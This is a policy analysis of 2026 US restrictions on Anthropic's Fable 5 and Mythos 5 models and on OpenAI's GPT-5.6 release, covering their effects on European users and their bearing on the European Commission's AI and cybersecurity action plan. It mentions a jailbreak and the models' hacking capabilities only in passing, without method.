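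Anthropic objected to the process as much as to the result. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the letter contained no standard that it could meet to get the models back. The company added that if models were always recalled over one narrow jailbreak, every new release in the industry would stop, because no company can prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing and had a great deal of money at stake, but Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a writer who has supported serious attempts at AI oversight, makes much the same complaint and argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, points out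 that American and British reviewers had both examined Fable 5 before its release.

On the public evidence, the order was much broader than the danger Amazon had demonstrated. A request for a short suspension of Fable 5, with the report attached and a deadline for joint testing, would have dealt with the jailbreak. Officials say they asked for a pause and did not get one, and Anthropic might have avoided the order if it had agreed. But the company says the request came with a 90-minute deadline and no details. Classified evidence could change this judgement, particularly if it concerned foreign access to Mythos.

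*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that Washington did not mean to cut off its allies. It says the order most likely covered foreign nationals as a by-product of using export control, the only legal tool immediately available, and that the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France. This is a fair account of 12 June, when officials had a few hours to act, but it fits 26 June less well. By then the Commerce Department had had two weeks to decide who could safely have Mythos 5, and every organisation it approved was American.

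## European users who lost access, and the Commission's response

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at about four in the morning, Paris and Berlin time, on Saturday, 13 June. Fable 5's users regained access from 1 July, but any Europeans who had been using Mythos 5 still had no access when the order ended. Most European politicians treated the two losses as one, although they differed greatly in length and importance.

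### Subscribers, developers and cloud customers

There is no public figure for how many Europeans used Fable 5. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, quotes Anthropic's description of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number is worldwide and, three days after the launch, probably included many people who could have selected the model but never had. According to Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers worldwide and says its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year. Many thousands of European firms probably had access to Fable 5 when it was withdrawn.

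These customers had the model for three days before losing access for 18, so few of them can have come to depend on it. They could go back to Opus 4.8, the best model they had before 9 June, or use GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model, which they could download and run on their own machines.

Fable 5 had already been passing Opus 4.8 the requests that looked like hacking, so security teams lost less than the headlines suggested. A hospital in Lyon that wanted to search its software for exploitable flaws had much the same tool on 13 June as on 12 June, but it lost a stronger model for programming and other ordinary work, including writing patches.

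Firms that used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had more work to do, because they often write a model's name into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients to look for systems that still pointed to either model. It also advised them to list which staff, business units and countries had had access, and to check whether any supplier was still sending traffic to the models. Switching to Opus 4.8 would keep a service running, but firms would still need to do that review.

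The cloud customers were also less certain when the model would return. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be back the next day in its own apps and on its developer platform. It gave no date for the three clouds, but promised to restore the model there "as quickly as possible". Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. The same terms applied in Europe and the United States.

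### Glasswing members

The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more for European security, but it is much harder to trace because Anthropic does not publish a full list of Glasswing's members. The order did not name the older Mythos Preview, and some organisations kept using it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed that they had kept using the Preview. Dragos protects industrial systems. The order's reported terms would not have stopped a European member from keeping the Preview too, but no European organisation has publicly confirmed that it did.

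Other Glasswing members lost access altogether, according to the same Bloomberg report. They may have had only Mythos 5. The organisations admitted on 2 June had to pass security checks before they could start, and Mythos 5 replaced the Preview a week later, so some may have gone straight to Mythos 5. Others may not have finished the checks by 12 June, in which case the order blocked access they had not yet received.

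NATO, which is based in Brussels but is not an EU body, was reportedly among the organisations admitted in June (9to5Mac, 2026, citing the Financial Times). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO among the bodies that the order cut off, along with unnamed European governments, companies and research institutions. NATO had used a Mythos model for ten days at most, if at all.

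### Whether ENISA had anything to lose

ENISA probably had no working access to Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 on 12 June. It was still negotiating the terms of Anthropic's offer in early June. However, several outlets reported that ENISA lost access to Mythos because of the order. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* attributes this to Bloomberg, and Constantin's article makes the same claim.

The Next Web's own coverage shows how the confusion could have arisen. On 25 June it counted ENISA among the users the order had cut off, but also wrote that Anthropic had been in talks about access for the agency only days before. A week earlier, its article *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* had described an offer that now conflicted with the American order. ENISA and Anthropic were still due to meet to continue negotiations that had begun months before.

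The Commission's September statement also suggests that the order interrupted ENISA's negotiations, but not its use of a model. Techzine quotes the Commission's spokesperson, Regnier, as saying that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing the model". He presented this as the result of work with Anthropic and did not say that the agency was regaining access.

EU bodies had OpenAI's models to work with in the meantime. By 10 September ENISA's included the new GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman.

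### Anthropic's staff outside the United States

The order also applied to Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Martin cites a New York Times report that the order could prevent staff in allied countries such as Britain and Canada from using the models. For a researcher in London, this meant losing the company's best programming tool. Anthropic has not said how many employees were affected.

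These employees regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, before any European organisation did. From then on, the US government decided access by employer, so a French engineer could use the model if he worked for a company on Lutnick's list, but a French bank could not.

### The unequal return

The approved organisations operate or defend critical infrastructure, and they included many of the largest American companies. The administration did not publicly explain how it chose them (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). A European electricity operator would also have met this description, so it could not tell from the published criteria why it was excluded, other than that it was not based in the United States.

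Four days later the order was no longer in force, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government before restoring its other partners' access to the model, including partners abroad. This is the strongest evidence that Anthropic did not regain sole control of the decision when the export control ended. The company no longer needed a licence, but it had just settled a serious dispute with the government and had reason to ask before sharing its most dangerous model with foreigners.

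The date on which European Glasswing members regained access to Mythos 5 is not public. British banks still could not use Mythos in mid-July, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer and the British government's adviser on AI in banking, took this as a sign that Britain urgently needed its own AI capabilities. The order alone can't explain the banks' lack of access, because European banks had been asking for the model since April. On 10 September the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, which covers defensive use only. ENISA is the first European public body known to have had access to the model. According to Techzine, neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute had Mythos 5.1 yet.

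### The Commission's response

The Commission first commented on Sunday, 14 June. Regnier acknowledged the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns that "need to be addressed", but called them a challenge for more than one country or company. He added that "contingency measures taken in this light should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission was looking at the practical consequences for European users, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

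Regnier objected to the way the order divided people by nationality, but he did not dispute that a government might have to restrict such a model or demand that Washington withdraw the order. Until 26 June the division by nationality had little practical effect, because Americans had lost the models too.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, was warmer towards Washington the next day. "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," she wrote on social media, and she called for cooperation on powerful models. But she also said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", meaning its ability to manage without foreign technology, and urged quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission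 had already presented such measures earlier in June, before the order. They would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

By about 24 June her criticism had become more direct. She said she did not consider the American export controls the right approach, according to the German news item *EU-Kommissarin kritisiert US-KI-Exportbeschränkungen* (2026). By then the Commission had also held talks with the White House about access.

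Europeans had little success in persuading the US to restore their access. Downing Street asked for an exemption for Britain and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. None of the four commitments Anthropic later made to the US government concerned foreign users. A meeting between Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France seems to have helped more. Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat to national security.

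### Politicians, companies and members of Parliament

The angriest reactions came from France, where politicians were preparing for a presidential election. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament who has challenged the EU's data-transfer agreement with the United States in court, called the order a "kill switch" and said it disproved the claim that Washington would never cut off Europe's digital services. Jordan Bardella, of the far right, urged support for the French AI company Mistral. The conservative Bruno Retailleau warned that a country that depends on others for its technology can be cut off overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." An IAPP essay on the episode collects these remarks and others from across French politics.

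Gabriel Attal, the candidate of President Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison is weak because countries that lose oil shipments cannot easily replace them, while Anthropic's customers could select an older model from the same menu.

Companies were more worried about another cut-off. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of Accenture, told Birchall that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea of an American cut-off until that weekend. Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud provider UpCloud, called the risk a question of business continuity. UpCloud sells an alternative to the American clouds, so he stood to gain from that view, but his customers had reason to be concerned. Birchall also cites a survey by CUDO Compute, another cloud company, in which 46% of British organisations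 said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep their AI work in home markets, while 43% said that cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty.

German industry associations made similar points. Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital association Bitkom, said that Germany and Europe depended on the goodwill of the American government for the strongest models. He expected effects on industry, public administration, security and science, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). In *Anthropic Embargo* (2026), published by the internet industry association eco, eco's Norbert Pohlmann describes powerful models as tools for analysing vulnerabilities and detecting attacks faster, and the association warns of consequences for cybersecurity. That warning applies well to Mythos 5 but much less to Fable 5. The European AI Forum,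 a federation of national AI associations, demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty.

In the European Parliament, the liberal group Renew Europe condemned Trump's decision on 15 June and called for faster investment in research and computing capacity. The group had already requested a debate on technological sovereignty for the following day, according to Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). Like Virkkunen's proposals, its campaign predated the order, which made it more urgent. When an Anthropic employee appeared before the Parliament's internal market committee on 14 July, members asked about the security of the company's products and Europe's reliance on them, IAPP reported.

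### Those who thought the harm small

Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, came closest to welcoming the loss, arguing that "Europe is better off without these models" because they posed serious cybersecurity risks and lacked sufficient safeguards. Her argument would be stronger if the order had permanently cut off attackers everywhere. A European ban would leave European defenders without the models, while criminals could still look for access elsewhere.

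The guest commentary *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 19 June 2026) makes a better case that the immediate damage was limited. It predicted that access would return, partly because Anthropic could hardly develop new models if its foreign researchers were not allowed to use them. Access to Fable 5 did return within two weeks. The commentary also argued that GPT-5.5 and open models only months behind could do most of the same work, and that European administrations had not yet built American models deeply into their services. It did expect the loss of the strongest models to matter for some kinds of cyber defence.

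It also argues that the blocks were foreseeable. The Biden administration's rule on exports of advanced AI chips had already put western Europe in the favoured tier and much of eastern Europe in a lower one. European governments had therefore seen Washington ration AI hardware among its allies, and could have tried to negotiate guaranteed access to the models.

Théodore Christakis, the law professor who wrote the IAPP essay, rejected the "kill switch" accusation partly because officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. He also saw some irony in the European anger, since a government had restricted a powerful model because it doubted the safeguards, and Europe itself recommends that kind of caution. European authorities would have come under pressure to act on a similar warning. From 2 August the Commission would be able to make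 a company withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Christakis still objected to the secrecy, the 90-minute deadline and the failure to warn allies.

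## The limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the US government's request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to US officials for about a month when the officials asked the company to hold it back from the public. News of the request came out on 25 June, thirteen days after the order to Anthropic. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the request showed Washington now had a policy for the whole industry and had not singled out Anthropic.

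The officials did not use export controls this time. OpenAI agreed to the request and linked its decision to an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump had signed on 2 June but federal agencies had not yet carried out.

### The executive order of 2 June

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that disagreement within the administration over how strict and how compulsory to make the order had delayed it for weeks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order Trump signed gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring a model's hacking abilities, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access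 to a covered model for up to 30 days.

Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, so a company that follows the framework shows its model first to the US government, then to those partners, and then to everyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the government's preview exclusive. Allied governments are not included in it, so a European agency can at best be one of the partners.

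The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The agencies' deadline was 1 August, and they had not finished the tests, the threshold or the framework when GPT-5.6 was ready in late June.

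### The request and the preview

The request came from two parts of the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the staff of the National Cyber Director. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited release on Wednesday, 24 June, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. He also discussed the model that day with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

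OpenAI's results partly support the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test called ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In trials on Firefox and on Chromium, the code underlying Google's Chrome, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks from start to finish, and rated it below the "critical" level in its safety policy.

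The limits also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, so it is hard to see what the public gained from waiting for it. The best argument for limiting Terra's release is that all three models became much better at exploiting flaws when OpenAI gave them more time to reason.

From 26 June about 20 companies could use the models through OpenAI's developer platform and its programming tool, Codex, but ChatGPT subscribers had to wait. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Altman told staff that approval went "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI described the process more mildly to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout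 of its most powerful model*, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Neither side published criteria for choosing customers.

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and "global partners". It accepted the limited release because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

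### Whether any European organisation took part

No European organisation is publicly known to have been among the 20 partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on the day of the launch, describes them as "a small set of US companies", but its wording is tentative and it gives no list. Probably few or none of the partners were European.

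European security teams could still use other OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, and eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026) reported that since May OpenAI had offered vetted European defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests.

Still, the delay came at a bad time for such a team. The bank had been asking for Mythos since April, and Sol was about to become the first model on general sale with comparable results on at least one test of hacking ability. OpenAI had designed its safeguards to allow vulnerability research and patch development, while Anthropic's safeguards had sent many such requests to an older model. The delay kept the bank from buying Sol for 13 days, which mattered but was short compared with the months that European authorities spent negotiating over Mythos.

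### How the request differed from an export control

The White House published no order to OpenAI and cited no legal authority to issue one, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had cited two legal provisions and threatened penalties. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. A customer who wanted to challenge the limits in court would have had no government order to contest.

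The practical effects also differed. Anthropic's customers lost a model they were already using, while OpenAI's kept the access they had on 25 June and had to wait for the new model. As far as anyone has reported, the request to OpenAI did not distinguish by nationality, so an American hospital outside the group of 20 waited as long as a French one.

It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. According to Axios, it had started working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut down its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But OpenAI agreed to customer-by-customer approval after the order of 12 June had shown what could happen to a company that refused. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls that order an implicit threat to every later release. Any company that receives a similar request from the White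 House now has good reason to agree.

### The release on 9 July

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and late that night OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general sale on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

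The restricted preview ran for two more days after the US government approved a broad release of GPT-5.6, though some coverage implied that it had already ended. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, for example, describes the approval as "ending a restricted preview". Most Europeans still could not use GPT-5.6 when the European Commission presented its action plan on Tuesday 7 July, and OpenAI did not announce the release date until it was already Wednesday in Brussels.

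The process took longer than the executive order envisaged. The order allows for up to 30 days of early access, but officials had been seeing previews of GPT-5.6 for about a month before the 13-day limited release began. The Next Web also noted that the order provided for a voluntary review, but the government ended up managing a list of customers.

### A framework that the White House has not published

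The agencies met their August deadline, but the administration decided not to publish the result. It classified the tests and the threshold, and said it would share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". The framework itself was not classified, but The Next Web reported that an official said the White House would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified.

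A few details came out through companies that attended a White House briefing on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art". Semafor reported that companies worried that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) feared that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

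Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the documents in August and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that advanced models should be "rigorously tested", but that the public should know how the government decides which ones to approve. In September the administration reached an agreement with the group on producing documents, but it then refused to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

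The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small site that follows AI lawsuits, summarises the index. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and released none. One is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, which is surprising because an official said in August that it was unclassified.

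Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The index does not name the models, so some of the messages may concern Mythos 5. But the first is dated the day before OpenAI's preview began, and the series continues for ten weeks after the White House official told Axios that the White House grants no permission. That denial may be correct about general releases, but it is hard to reconcile with the clearances for early access listed in the government's index.

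### Whether this amounts to licensing

In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies get the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reports that the White House again denied that it approves releases. By October Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner had made the full argument in August for the Center for American Progress, writing that the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, and that no single step created this power.

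A licence normally has three features: an applicant needs permission, an authority can refuse it, and anyone who goes ahead without it faces consequences. In practice, OpenAI needed permission for at least the preview of GPT-5.6, and the Anthropic order provided the threat of consequences. There is less evidence of refusal, since no company is publicly known to have been finally denied permission to release a covered model. The executive order also still disclaims any licensing power, which a company could cite in court. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June and July, but later releases may not all have worked the same way.

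OpenAI launched its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September after a voluntary government review. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that officials had asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI still limited the model at first to businesses in Daybreak, its programme for security work. Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability, and the company wanted to give businesses time to repair their systems (Semafor, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

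Europeans therefore had to wait for Astra, but so did paying customers elsewhere, and Altman apologised to them for a "messy" launch. ENISA had the model within a week, so *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), an anonymous blog post by The AI Downside, is wrong to claim that it did not reach Europe "at all". The post is right about a narrower problem. OpenAI offered no option to keep Astra's data processing inside the EU, which is an obstacle for organisations that must keep their data there. Later that month, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026).

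These delays show that Europe can be left waiting even without an American order. US officials examine a model before launch, while the Commission has the power to evaluate one only once it is on the European market, as Constantin points out.

### The case for and against review before release

The case for early review is that a release is hard to undo. Once a model is public, attackers can use it within hours, and customers start to depend on it. GPT-5.6 compares well with Fable 5 here because officials raised their concerns about OpenAI's models before launch and tested them for two weeks, and no one lost access. The government can also test a model against knowledge its developer lacks, such as weaknesses in classified networks, and it does not lose sales when a launch is delayed.

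For these reasons, some critics of the administration want the government to have stronger powers. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the executive order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. In Olaizola Rosenblat's view, the most valuable part is a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government discloses its reasons and the courts and Congress can overrule it.

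Among opponents, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if a company earns nothing until the White House is satisfied, an administration can extract concessions unrelated to security, including over what a model may output. Conner gives the example of a president who lets one party use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other. An essay in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and the executive order cites none.

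Delay also harms security, as OpenAI said, because defenders wait along with attackers. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, thought the June restrictions could slow American companies and shift sales to Chinese ones. Two weeks is too short for much of that to happen. The exemption for open models is a bigger weakness, because a criminal can download a capable Chinese model that no American official has reviewed. Reviewing closed models gives defenders some extra months at best, which is still useful if they get the model during that time.

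Most of these objections are to the administration's unchecked discretion rather than to testing, and it could answer many of them without revealing anything an attacker could use. The weakest part of its case is its refusal to publish the framework, a firm time limit, the criteria for trusted partners and a way to appeal, which it could do while keeping its tests classified.

It is also the part that matters most to Europe. Conner asks whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments, and the public cannot answer without seeing the framework. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the US government will move towards giving different countries different versions of the same model. No one has shown that this is happening with GPT-5.6 or Astra. But a European agency that wants early access to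 a covered model cannot find out whether it is eligible, whom to ask, or whether a refusal came from the company or the White House.

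## How the action plan came about, and what part the blocks played

The German financial news agency dpa-AFX linked the plan to the American blocks on the day the Commission presented it. *Nach US-Blockade* (2026) was headlined "Nach US-Blockade: EU soll besser auf KI-Sperren reagieren" ("After US blockade: EU to respond better to AI blocks"). Its opening sentence also starts with "nach" ("after") and refers first to the US government's temporary blocks on AI models for uncovering software vulnerabilities, then to Europe's need for better protection from powerful AI.

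"Nach" means "after" and, like "following" in English, can suggest a cause without stating one. The Record similarly wrote that the plan "follows" the American restrictions. Either report could mean only that the blocks came first, or that the Commission wrote the plan because of them. Or the Commission may already have been working on a plan and changed parts of it because of the blocks.

The dates are easy to check. Both blocks began before 7 July, although the GPT-5.6 block had not quite ended by then. The other two readings depend on when the Commission started work and on what it wrote.

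### What the Commission adopted

The action plan is a communication, a document that sets out the Commission's policy for the European Parliament and national governments. It creates no new legal duties, and Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it. Its nine main actions fall under three pillars. One covers access to the most advanced models and their safety. Under it, the EU would have a testing platform and the Blueprint, the guidance on how European organisations can obtain such models, by the end of 2026, and its own capacity to evaluate models in 2027. Another covers defence, with advice from ENISA, faster handling of vulnerability reports and a campaign to repair the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. The third covers Europe's own industry, with a competition to build AI that helps repair flaws, access to publicly funded computing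 centres, and training. In much of the rest of the plan, the Commission urges governments and companies to apply existing laws, such as the NIS2 Directive on the security of critical sectors. Bertuzzi found little in the plan beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies.

Preparing for another cut-off is therefore a small part of a broad document. The measure in dpa-AFX's headline takes up one sentence of the section on the Blueprint.

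### Calls for a plan before the order

The Commission had promised the plan at least 24 days before the order. In a European Parliament debate on cybersecurity on 19 May, the centre-right EPP, the social democrats, the liberal Renew Europe group and The Left all called for a dedicated European strategy on the risks from models such as Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, thought Europe had a few months at most to build its own systems. He wanted to turn ENISA into a task force for AI cybersecurity and to certify AI security tools so that companies knew which to trust. Markéta Gregorová, speaking for the Greens, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible".

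Virkkunen replied that existing laws already gave the EU the framework and tools it needed, if everyone fully implemented them. She promised to present "a list of actions" on AI and cybersecurity "in the coming weeks", and to work with partners who share the EU's values. The action plan closely matches that description. It lists actions, relies on existing law, and has a chapter on working with "like-minded partners". The Commission presented it seven weeks after the debate.

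The European Conservative's *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up* (2026) probably describes the same debate, since it discusses American control of Mythos at length without mentioning the order. It reports that the Commission planned to present a cybersecurity strategy before the end of the summer. Several members argued that if only selected organisations could use the best American models, Europe would lose control of part of its security. Virkkunen told them Europe did not want to keep depending on defensive tools developed by others.

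The pressure had been building since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. On 21 April CERT-EU, which helps protect the EU institutions' networks, published advice urging defenders to adapt to AI that finds vulnerabilities. The Commission cites that advice twice in the plan. By 29 April senior cybersecurity officials in government and industry were calling for a European rival to Mythos, according to a Politico report relayed in *Europe urged to build rival AI after Anthropic's Mythos debut* (Gülen, 2026). At about the same time, bank supervisors and finance ministers were asking for access to Mythos.

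The complaint about who gets the models is just as old. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, published in May, one critic says that a company creates a "bottleneck" when it distributes such models selectively, which can affect Europe's technological sovereignty. At that point Anthropic was choosing which partners got access, and no government had formally blocked anyone.

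The plan's proposals on European industry also draw on the Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals on chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software that the Commission published on 3 June, before the order. A draft was circulating in late May, and Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks to harness open source in its tech sovereignty strategy* reports that it already included the aim of developing European alternatives in critical digital infrastructure where the EU depends on others. The action plan takes from the package the proposed law on cloud and AI, the proposal for a large European investment fund, and the open-source strategy behind the repair campaign.

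Most of the plan therefore has a known origin before 12 June. Parliament had asked for a strategy, access to the models, a bigger role for ENISA and investment in European AI. It got some version of each, although Groothuis did not get his certification system. Writing a twelve-page policy covering several Commission departments, ENISA and the member states from scratch would also have been difficult in the 25 days between the order and the plan. The scale of Parliament's demands makes it unlikely that the "list of actions" promised in May was a much smaller project that the order turned into a full plan, although nothing public shows how long the list was meant to be.

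### From the order to the plan

The Commission treated the order as support for a policy it already had. On 14 June a spokesperson called the order another example of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026).

But the order did give Europeans direct experience of their dependence on American technology, which they had mostly discussed in theory. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, described this dependence as "something that we have always known, but never really felt" in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

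The US order also disrupted the Commission's own negotiations. On 1 July, the day after the order ended, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", and said it would "intensify" its talks with the company, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Officials were finishing their plan on access to advanced models at the time.

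The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), an American policy group, gives the most balanced account of these influences. It traces the pressure for a strategy to the launch of Mythos in April and months of European concern about access. In its view, the temporary export controls and Europe's wider push for technological independence "added urgency" to discussions already under way.

That is plausible, but the timing shows little sign of extra urgency. Virkkunen had promised her list in the coming weeks, and seven weeks reasonably fits that promise. The plan came out well before the end of the summer, but there is no evidence that the Commission had intended to wait that long. By 6 July, the plan was on the Commission's agenda for the next day, according to I-Com's *Digital, sustainability and health. The Brussels' weekly agenda in a nutshell* (2026). The order might have prevented a delay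 or made departments more willing to agree on difficult passages, but neither effect would be visible from outside the Commission.

### Traces of the blocks in the text

Comparing the final text with a draft from before 12 June would best show what the order changed, but no such draft is publicly known. The next best test is whether a passage describes a problem that Europeans already had in May or one they first met in June.

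The Commission does not name the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI or either company's models in the plan, though it does name France, Germany and the UK's AI Security Institute. Three passages still seem to refer to American decisions.

In the plan's introduction, the European Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the strongest capabilities. This fits the June events well, particularly the preview of GPT-5.6, for which neither OpenAI nor the White House published criteria for choosing customers. It fits the spring equally well, when Anthropic chose Glasswing's members and the White House objected to its adding more. Later, the Commission calls access decisions "provider-specific and often non-European", and accepts that companies may have good safety reasons to limit access. This mainly describes programmes like Glasswing. The Commission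 could have written all of this in May, and outside critics were already saying much the same.

In its provision on contingency measures, the Commission wants the Blueprint to define what the EU should do if access is "restricted or withdrawn by a provider or a third-country authority". In EU documents a "third country" is any country outside the Union, so the phrase could cover China or Britain as well as the United States. However, the only authority known to have withdrawn access to such a model was the US Commerce Department, on 12 June. The Record also links the provision to the US action and explains the measures as a response to a cut-off of that kind.

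The European complaints of April and May, from the Bundesbank, the finance ministers and members of Parliament, were about not having access to Mythos. They had little reason to plan for losing a model they didn't have. The June order showed that a government could take a model away from people already using it, including paying customers of a product on general sale.

The section's layout also slightly supports the idea that the Commission added this provision late. The section first lists what the Blueprint will contain, then says that the document will create no obligations and will serve as a basis for international cooperation. It turns to contingency measures only after that, when the description seems complete. The summary of the Blueprint in the list of key actions leaves them out. But drafters also put minor points last, so the layout would be weak evidence without the history.

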